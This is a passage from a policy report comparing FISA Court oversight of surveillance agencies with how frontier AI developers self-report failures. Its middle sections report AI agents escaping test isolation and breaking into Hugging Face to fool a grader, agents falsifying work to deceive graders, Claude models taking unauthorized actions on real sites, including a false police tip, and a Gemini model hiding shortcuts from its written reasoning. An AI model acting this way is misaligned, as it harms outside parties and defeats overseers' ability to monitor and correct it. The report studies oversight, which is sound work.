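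The EU's rules probably would not apply, since the AI Act largely excludes testing and development before a model goes on the market, and also purely internal use. This is less certain if the company plans to sell the model in Europe later, because the Commission thinks some duties cover a model's whole life cycle. If the model were already on sale there, a signatory to the code would probably have to report a serious break-in within five days. Executive Order 14409 would not require a report in any of these cases.

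Something close to this example happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in an internal test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At a state hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI and outside investigators made the details public instead. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks the governor should have signed an earlier and broader bill.

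OpenAI now wants California to toughen its AI law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 18 November the state government recommended expanding incident reporting and requiring outside checks (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The legislature would still have to act on these proposals.

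### Which employees the laws protect

If a company decides not to report an incident, the state may still hear about it from an employee. SB 53 forbids retaliation against a "covered employee", defined as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible.

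The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk or has violated the law. The protection covers disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to the press. Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal channel and send them monthly updates on any investigation.

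The engineer who discovered the break-in would probably not be a covered employee, because writing software does not involve managing risk. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a violation of SB 53, but a company does not violate SB 53 by keeping quiet about an incident it is not required to report. A member of the risk team would have a better claim if the break-in gave reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe.

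The whistleblower part of SB 53 also has a slightly wider definition of a critical safety incident, which includes model-weight theft that damages property. The law uses this definition only to determine which employees are covered, which limits its effect. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions. The EU's act extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to people who report violations of the act.

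### A classified test run by the NSA

Executive Order 14409 lets the government test some models itself instead of relying on developers' reports. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

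The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered, and can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order says it does not authorize any mandatory license or permit for new models.

Testing has an advantage over the state laws because officials can see for themselves what a model does. But the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order also concerns only hacking, so it might not cover a model that is dangerous mainly because it could help design a pathogen. And because the access period comes before a release, officials may never test a model that a developer keeps for internal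 use.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes White House adviser David Sacks welcoming the cut because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. It also quotes Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute think tank, on why the program is not fully voluntary: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label."

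Koopman is right about the label, though the order itself attaches no duty to it. The consequences may come from elsewhere. A post on WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, describes a covered model as a strong candidate for export controls. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, expect that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts. De Mooy notes that the government used an export control order that summer to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. A developer that saw this might reasonably hesitate to refuse access.

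### How much needs to be secret

De Mooy wrote in early August that the White House intended to keep the framework secret. She also noted reports that, within days of the order, the administration had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal center that tests AI models, to stop publishing its assessments.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published list of hacking tasks would show attackers what the government fears most, and developers could train their models to score well or badly on it. Test results may describe unfixed software flaws. California's legislature exempted incident reports from its public records law on similar grounds, saying they could contain information that threatens public safety. Companies may also be more candid in private, as Bates argued about the intelligence agencies in 2014.

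De Mooy accepts that pre-release review is reasonable and that some technical details should stay classified, but she objects that the government has also hidden the rules, so developers cannot predict whether their models will be covered. WSGR Data Advisor adds that they have little ability to challenge the decision. About 100 organizations have early access to models under unpublished criteria. De Mooy wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, and yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. She points out that export rules for encryption have long combined public thresholds with classified methods of assessment.

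The FISA Court's history supports her distinction. Until 2013 the government kept secret both its surveillance operations and the court's broad reading of the phone-records law, even though that reading was a legal rule and there was much less reason to hide it. The list of capabilities that make a model "covered" is also a rule, and attackers would learn very little if it were published in general terms.

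Several government offices can read incident reports that are kept secret from the public. New York's law allows its office to pass reports to other government bodies, and Narayan proposes sharing them securely with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. More officials could then compare what a developer had told each of them, though they would still see only the incidents that the developer had decided to report.

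## What AI developers' disclosures revealed and omitted, 2025 to 2026

California did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside investigators published detailed accounts of it. Anthropic and Google also disclosed failures in 2026 that outsiders would have had trouble discovering. The companies still decided which of their records to search, and usually what to redact.

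### Who detected the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, and meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on the test. OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) together give this sequence:

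| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents in training using a shared message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI staff to agents using a message board during a hacking test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal server, and shuts it down |
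| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has detected an intrusion by an unknown AI agent |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | Agents attack OpenAI's own systems and set off an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and informs Hugging Face |
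| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face detected the breach first, though OpenAI's initial announcement is confusing on this point. OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's servers. But directly after describing how its models had got into those servers, it wrote that its own security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The technical report shows that the alert behind this discovery came three days after Hugging Face's announcement and concerned a separate attack, which had not contributed to the breach.

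OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents nine days after it began and almost two months after the first warning signs. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. The staff who investigated the June alert understood that agents were using a message board, but in early July the leaders in charge of incident response did not know the board existed. The NSA had a similar problem in 2006, when the people who knew how the alert list worked did not correct the lawyer who was describing it to the court.

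OpenAI told Hugging Face about the link between its models and the intrusion the same day it discovered it, and told the public the next day. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to the police. It had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but did not know whose model was behind them. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

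OpenAI's July announcement left out the alerts of June and early July. It also described one of the two models involved as "pre-release", which suggests that OpenAI planned to release it. A week later, OpenAI said the model was an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release. The public would probably never have heard of this model without the breach.

### What the outside investigators could check

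OpenAI let three investigators examine the agents' behavior. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice so it could answer questions about the data and provide a more complete set of transcripts, which record what each agent did and wrote.

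The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. They also corrected part of OpenAI's first account. OpenAI had said that its models broke in to get the test's solutions. METR concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated grader worked so that they could fool it.

But OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the earlier training incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI's own investigation. METR therefore could not check whether OpenAI had handled the early alerts properly. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, and it limited the report to 30 verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning. METR said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted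 it.

The transcripts were also an imperfect record. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. In about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had made small falsifications to try to deceive the grader. The FISA Court's auditors often worked with incomplete logs, but the searches they audited could not alter those logs.

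METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. It also disclosed that it depends on good relations with AI companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators after the next incident. METR acknowledged that this affected some judgment calls in drafting and redaction, but stood by its conclusions. Any investigator who needs an invitation would probably face the same problem.

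METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. OpenAI has since widened that coverage, according to the company's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026).

### Anthropic's searches of its own records

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems. It had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. The tests came from an outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

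The search missed a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had left out some transcripts of runs with internet access. Staff noticed these in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and found a break-in from January. Anthropic therefore discovered the break-in about seven months after it happened, partly because an outside organization was about to review transcripts.

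Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts from many kinds of training and testing. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is fairly reassuring, because the search was much broader than before and caught the known cases. But the result still depends on how well Claude judges the behavior of other Claude models, and on whether the company has a complete list of its own records. The NSA did not have such a list when it reviewed searches of upstream data in 2016.

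On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more cases, which it considered much less severe. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on paid or protected data, or evaded limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic told the agencies and briefed the White House, but did not name the organizations publicly. It said it withheld the names partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

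One of the agencies was the Philadelphia police. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) that in July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to the department's website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm, but the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The department had the tip, but a false tip on a public website looks much the same whoever sent it, and only Anthropic had the transcript showing that Claude was responsible.

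The delay would have been harder to excuse if a detective had acted on the tip. Anthropic called the impact of these cases minimal, which seems right for the known cases, but it also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Outsiders cannot check most of its descriptions because the company deliberately omitted names and other details. An affected agency can compare the account with its web logs, but only for its own website.

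The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found another case in a hacking test. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Because the institute ran the test and had the transcripts, it did not have to wait for Anthropic to notice the problem or decide whether to report it. It published its findings on 4 August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October, alongside an independent report.

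### Failures only the developer could see

In October 2026, Google disclosed a mistake that no website or police department could have noticed. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of cheating. In one training run, Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts, such as finding a way to pass a test without doing the task, and accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning too.

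Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) reports that shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Someone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have greatly overestimated how well the training was working. Reported violations of Section 702 were similarly misleading during the pandemic, when they fell because auditors had suspended visits.

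Google found the mistake itself and used it to illustrate why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The disclosure is valuable because other developers could easily make the same mistake. It also supports an existing Google policy, so it was less embarrassing to publish than a break-in. Outsiders can test the general effect on models they train themselves, but only Google can confirm what happened in this run.

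Anthropic disclosed a longer-lasting failure in its August 2026 risk report. The company uses classifiers, automated filters that block its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors' conversations with the models lacked these filters for about eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The article calls this the most serious item in the risk report, although most news coverage led with the report's higher estimate of the risk from misalignment.

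A customer who tested Anthropic's public products during those months would not have found the gap, because the filters worked there. Contractors might have noticed that the models answered questions they should have refused, but only by asking such questions. The public learned about the gap roughly four months after it closed.

### Why METR agreed with a report it criticized

Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded in August that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low, up from very low in February. The argument included claims that the models probably could not do much harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from some other kinds of misalignment.

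Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one. They could not search the company's records for evidence omitted from both versions. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. METR changed some wording after feedback from the company, but none of its conclusions.

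METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

A reviewer can accept a conclusion and still reject much of the argument for it. If a model cannot carry out a catastrophic attack, the risk is low even if its aims are bad and nobody is monitoring it. But this reason weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic would then have to rely on the evidence about aims and safeguards, which METR considered inadequate.

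The internal version also included some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since publishing weaknesses could help someone evade the monitoring. But readers of the public report would have formed too favorable a view of it.

Although Anthropic did not use its veto, the veto still makes the review less informative. The public would probably not have heard of a review the company had blocked, so it cannot tell whether the published ones are typical. METR expected different terms in future.

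### Whether Anthropic's research was moving twice as fast

METR had much better access for its next assessment, which asked how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because models that help build their successors could leave less time to test each one. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

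METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was an index combining many test scores, on which Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That estimate is sensitive to the method of analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

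METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind the overall estimate. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some of the redacted material was hard to describe without revealing it.

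Anthropic's reason is plausible. If its research methods spread, competitors could build dangerous models sooner, and METR's assessment would have contributed to the problem it was studying. But the same information is commercially valuable, and because Anthropic itself decided what to redact, an outsider cannot tell how much it removed for safety and how much for business. Redactions don't have to be this extensive. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it.

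METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

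Anthropic's best estimate was below two, so the public statement was not false. But it presented an uncertain estimate as a fairly definite denial, and readers had no way to know that. Judges reading the NSA's reports on the alert list had the same difficulty, although the NSA's description was wrong.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety framework has an early warning threshold for research that AI has sped up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of July was low, but thought the company might already have crossed this threshold. In May, METR (2026) had also found that the company's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion, in part because it relied on a small staff survey with badly designed questions.

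On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Because the threshold covers both expected and observed acceleration, the company could say so without conceding that its August report had been wrong.

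### OpenAI's disputed safeguards

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for hacking ability. In February 2026, after its release, the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own framework required safeguards at this level against misalignment, such as the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. The group also argued that OpenAI had broken California's law by releasing the model without these safeguards.

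According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only if a model combined high hacking ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without supervision. OpenAI did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous but maintained that it had complied with the law.

Outsiders found this problem within days of the release by comparing the framework with OpenAI's safety report on the model. They could argue about the framework's meaning as well as OpenAI could, but they could not determine whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no definitive test for it and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face five months later worked together for days, but they ran on newer models, so their behavior is weak evidence about this one.

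OpenAI's reading may well be what the framework's writers intended. But the company wrote it, knew before the release that the model had reached the "high" level, and could have clarified the rule first. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and a similar principle would give developers a reason to write clearer frameworks. Walton was unsympathetic for much the same reason when the NSA offered its own definition of "archived data" after breaking the court's order.

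California's Attorney General could ask a court to decide what OpenAI's framework meant, but does not appear to have announced any finding in the case.

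## How far the comparison holds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly chose which of their own records to search for failures, much as the NSA and the FBI had done for years. An AI regulator can judge how worrying that is partly by how well self-reporting worked for the FISA Court. The table lists the eleven main surveillance failures that have become public.

| Failure | Duration | Who found it | What hid it | Court's response |
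|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet metadata outside the approved categories | About 5 years, 2004–2009 | NSA lawyers | "Categories" of data, badly explained to staff | Renewed the program in 2010 with conditions |
| Phone alert list | 2 years 8 months, 2006–2009 | Justice Department lawyers | "Archived data" | Approved search numbers itself for a time |
| Upstream bundles | More than 3 years, to 2011 | NSA | "Communication" | Refused part of the certification until the rules changed |
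| Data the NSA should have deleted | Not public; reported 2015 | Not public | Systems that the deletion process missed | Demanded an explanation, then renewed |
| Banned searches of upstream data | At least 2015–2016 | NSA inspector general and compliance office | Tools that included the data by default | Withheld renewal until "about" collection ended |
| Unauthorized call records | More than 2 years, 2015–2018 | NSA analysts | Faulty records from phone companies | Unclear; the NSA deleted the records |
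| Carter Page applications | 11 months of surveillance, 2016–2017 | Justice Department inspector general | A fact check that ignored omissions | Ordered reforms and personal attestations |
| Unsupported claims in other FBI applications | Applications from 2014–2019 | Justice Department inspector general | Missing files; a narrow view of "material" | Ordered an assessment of the errors |
| Improper FBI searches | About 2016–2021 | Justice Department lawyers | A log that did not mark Americans | Required written reasons; kept renewing |
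| FBI participants filter | Start unknown, to early 2025 | Justice Department lawyers | "Query" | Renewed after the FBI switched it off |
| Other filter tools | Not public; ruling in March 2026 | Not public | "Query" | Renewed but reportedly ordered changes |

Justice Department lawyers found three of these failures, and the department's inspector general found two. NSA staff brought three to light, though the upstream bundles were not really a discovery, because the devices were working as engineers had designed them to. The NSA's inspector general and compliance office both helped find another. The government has not said publicly who noticed the remaining two. Leaks did not uncover any of the eleven, but they did inform the public. The American Prospect points out that people know only from the press that the program can run until March 2027.

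The judges found none either, as one would expect of a court without investigators. They still deserve some credit, since nobody would know the size of the upstream problem if Bates had not kept asking about it.

The count leaves out every failure that nobody has found. If an NSA tool had been breaking the rules unnoticed since 2015, it would be missing from the table, even though its duration would be among the longest. The table therefore can't show what share of failures the government reports, and it probably understates how long they last. The totals also depend on how one groups the violations. NSA reviewers found several more problems in the phone program in 2009, and counting each separately would put the agency well ahead.

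### The case for the court

Former judges defend the system most confidently. Bates (2014), commenting on behalf of the judiciary, wrote that a judge on duty can routinely consider 40 or more applications a week, partly because the government answers the court's questions candidly. Bates thought an outside advocate would add little on the facts, since the advocate could not interview the target or investigate independently. Boasberg told a privacy conference in March 2026 that the judges send back about one application in five for changes (MLex, 2026). He said they ask, for example, how the government knows that the target, rather than his wife, will use a particular computer.

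Those examples concern individual targets. For whole programs, Margulies argues in *Searching for Federal Judicial Power* (2017) that a compliance notice typically begins a long exchange in which the court presses the government for corrections. His main example is Bates's demand for a sample in 2011, and he credits a similar process with the end of "about" collection in 2017. He doubts that Congress could do as well. Its members have little time for oversight, and he suggests that the executive branch did not fully accept responsibility in its written account to them of the 2009 phone violations.

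The strongest support for the argument is that the same government lawyers return to the same small court every year, so a lie that a judge later discovers could hurt them far more than an early admission. The judge can also refuse to renew approval. Bates and Collyer both withheld it, and the NSA gave up data and methods that it would presumably have preferred to keep.

By 2021 Margulies was less confident. He wanted the court to make the Justice Department and the FBI check each other properly, but the court could do so only if both gave it accurate information. He called this a paradox and proposed giving the court a public advocate and a technical expert.

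### The case against it

Goitein (2026), testifying to the Senate Judiciary Committee, described rules the agencies had repeatedly broken and numbers they had not wanted to produce. She said the FBI had never complied with a requirement, in force from 2018 to 2024, to get a court order in some criminal investigations. The government has never estimated how many Americans' messages it collects under Section 702. Officials first said that making an estimate would itself invade privacy. The Obama administration then agreed to provide one, the first Trump administration withdrew the promise, and the Biden administration did not provide one either.

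Goitein does not accept the fall in FBI searches as a success. She compares the FBI to a burglar who used to rob a whole neighborhood and expects praise for now robbing only one house. That is a fair objection to the number of searches that remain, but the fall is still relevant to whether oversight can change an agency's behavior. Her better point is that the FBI's total leaves out other agencies. Searches about Americans by the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center rose from 4,684 in 2022 to 7,845 in 2024.

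Bates's comments unintentionally support the critics. In January 2014 he wrote that the courts did not know how often the government searched Section 702 data for particular Americans, though he guessed that such searches were common. Almost five years passed before Boasberg ruled that the FBI was conducting them unconstitutionally.

Donohue attributes part of this to a change in the court's work. From 1978 to 2001, the court issued more than 14,000 orders and one public opinion, and its work was essentially to grant warrants. It now has a role Congress did not envision in 1978, policing an executive branch that "makes technical errors, fails to comply with court orders, omits critical information" and misrepresents facts.

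Berman's *Reimagining Surveillance Law* offers the most thorough criticism. She considers frequent violations inevitable under the present rules. Violations are hard to detect, and after 2001 the agencies deliberately used their powers up to the legal limit. Michael Hayden, who then ran the NSA, liked to talk about getting chalk dust on his cleats, like a player who runs along the edge of the field. An agency that always works at the boundary will often cross it by accident. Berman accepts that most violations were inadvertent but does not find this reassuring, because rules that well-meaning people regularly break are not working. She also criticizes the court for letting practices continue while the government worked on fixing them.

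### Where the delays occurred

Separating the time before government lawyers understood a problem from the time after resolves most of the disagreement. In 2009 Justice Department lawyers reported the alert list to the court six days after they first asked how it worked. In 2011 they wrote to Bates eleven days after the NSA explained upstream collection to them. Nearly all of the delay came earlier, inside the government, as information passed from the people who operated the systems to the lawyers who described them to the judges.

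A duty of candor usually gets lawyers to disclose facts they know, though there are exceptions. At the October 2016 hearing, for example, the government did not mention the NSA's internal reviews. The duty also cannot make a lawyer disclose something that an engineer never mentioned.

The court's defenders are largely right about what happened after disclosure, and its critics are largely right about the years before it. The earlier period is more worrying for AI regulators, because a power to refuse or punish is useless until somebody reports a problem.

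### Following the rules without asking whether they are good

Schlanger (2014), in *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap*, identifies a problem that would remain even if the agencies reported every violation immediately. Hundreds of people in the intelligence agencies and their oversight offices check whether a program is lawful, but far fewer ask whether its benefits justify the harm to privacy. In a preview of the article, Just Security's *The Problem With Legalism in the Surveillance State*, she counts more than a dozen offices that work on compliance or civil liberties, and only the two newest and smallest had a role in policy.

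Schlanger thinks that law can crowd out the question of whether a program is a good idea. Compliance takes up most of the available attention, and officials treat a court's approval as proof that the program is a good idea. When the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviewed Section 702 and did not call it illegal, the board's other criticisms had little effect. Schlanger argues that judicial review has real but limited benefits, and that these benefits make political change harder.

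Something similar may be starting in AI. California said the law did not require a report of the Hugging Face hack. That was probably correct, but it did not address whether the state should know about such hacks. Safety frameworks began as companies' statements of what they should do. California now penalizes large developers for breaking their frameworks, which gives company lawyers a reason to write narrower promises and interpret them narrowly. The state has since recommended broader reporting, so its law has not ended the policy debate.

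Daphna Renan, another legal scholar, sees the court as a supervisor of administration. Judges traditionally apply the Fourth Amendment to one search at a time, but *The Fourth Amendment as Administrative Governance* (Renan, 2016) points out that surveillance now runs continuously and that agencies' internal practices determine how far it reaches. The FISA Court therefore spends much of its effort on agencies' internal rules. In *The FISC's Stealth Administrative Law* (2016), Renan welcomes much of this because rules can deal with a whole system. But she calls the result "anemic at best" because it lacks the safeguards that limit rulemaking by other agencies. Most federal agencies, for example, must publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it.

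AI developers do slightly better on publicity, since they publish their frameworks. But a company can amend its framework without answering anybody's comments.

### From agencies to companies

Work connecting surveillance oversight with AI mostly concerns AI that the government uses. EPIC mentions the FISA Court's complaints about undisclosed violations when it argues that overseers must know which AI methods the intelligence agencies use. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* proposes the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board as a model for supervising such systems. In July 2026, Just Security argued that language models substantially undermine the court-approved minimization procedures. None of these works applies the court's record to the companies that develop frontier models. Applying it to them is an inference from two separate bodies of evidence, as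 are the following judgments about how the agencies and the companies differ.

An AI regulator is weaker than the FISA Court because most AI laws do not require companies to get permission, as the intelligence agencies must. The NSA made its largest concessions, in 2011 and 2017, while a judge was withholding approval. Neither California nor New York could hold back a model after receiving a bad report, though the European Commission's fines may eventually create comparable pressure. One advantage of a system without permits is that a company that isn't seeking approval has less reason to make its model sound safe to the regulator.

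Companies also have competitors, investors and potential plaintiffs, who can help an overseer. Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did, while most people under foreign intelligence surveillance never find out about it. Anthropic disclosed in a filing for investors that it had met its threshold for faster research, and a company that misleads investors can face lawsuits. But competition pushes developers to move fast and gives them a commercial reason to redact outside assessments such as METR's. Market pressure therefore helps most when a failure harms an outsider who can detect it, and least when all the evidence is inside the company.

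Outsiders can test a released model, which is the biggest difference in the AI regulator's favor. Bates's objection that an advocate would have no independent source of facts does not apply when a researcher can use the product. No FISA Court judge could have tried out the NSA's alert list the way the UK AI Security Institute could run its own test of Claude Mythos 5.

That advantage disappears during internal deployment. It is only partial for products on sale, because a company may also run other versions with different safeguards, as Anthropic did for its contractors.

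The speed of AI development makes reports less useful. The NSA ran its alert list in much the same way for almost three years, and the judges had many chances to ask about it. An AI company may replace a model before a reviewer has finished studying it. Between February and August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low, so a regulator reading only one report a year could have relied on the old estimate for months. The release reports and internal-use summaries in the California and New York laws reduce this problem. Replacing models quickly may also retire some faulty systems sooner, though a company can carry the same fault into the next model.

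The last difference is that AI developers may be less able to explain what they have built than the NSA was. In 2009 nobody at the NSA understood the whole phone program, but its engineers could examine the system and explain it within months. AI developers may have every record of what a model did and still not know why it did it.

*The Double Black Box* (Deeks, 2025) examines what happens when this kind of ignorance combines with official secrecy. The outer box is the secrecy that already makes national security decisions hard for the public to see. The inner box is the AI system, whose decisions can be opaque "even to their creators", according to Lawfare's description of the book. According to a review, *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), the book is about how to hold the executive branch accountable for using such systems.

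A private developer's secrecy is usually easier to lift than the NSA's, since it covers trade secrets and security precautions that a legislature could require the company to share with a regulator. But disclosure would accomplish less than it would have at the NSA, even if the developer were completely honest. An NSA engineer could have told Walton what the alert list did, whereas nobody may know why an AI model misbehaved or whether it would do so again.

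*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and reaches a similar conclusion. Some American courts use a secret statistical formula to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Publishing the formula would solve much of the problem, but disclosure helps less with frontier models that can recognize a test and change their behavior. Rost presents this as a hypothesis, because one person rated all six cases and the most capable systems also had the weakest oversight. The hypothesis does fit the small falsifications that METR found in the Hugging Face transcripts.

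Poor understanding of AI makes even truthful reports less reliable, but it also reduces the developer's advantage over outsiders. The FISA Court was trying to learn facts that people at the NSA already knew. An AI developer often has to run experiments to learn how its model behaves, and a skilled outsider with the same access to the model and its records could run many of the same experiments.

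## Ways to check AI developers' reports

An outsider can run such experiments only with access to the model and its records, and today the developer usually decides who gets that access. Illinois has passed a law that will require large developers to give auditors access, and members of Congress want to go further. A rough way to test these and other remedies against the surveillance record is to ask whether they would have exposed a known failure sooner. The answers are partly guesswork, since nobody tried most of these remedies on the intelligence agencies.

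### Outside audits

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but negotiators removed it from the RAISE Act under heavy industry influence, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

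The main proposal in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House with Democrat Lori Trahan among its sponsors. Under the bill, large developers would hire an auditor every year to check whether they are following their own safety frameworks. The very largest would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safeguards are good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

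| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
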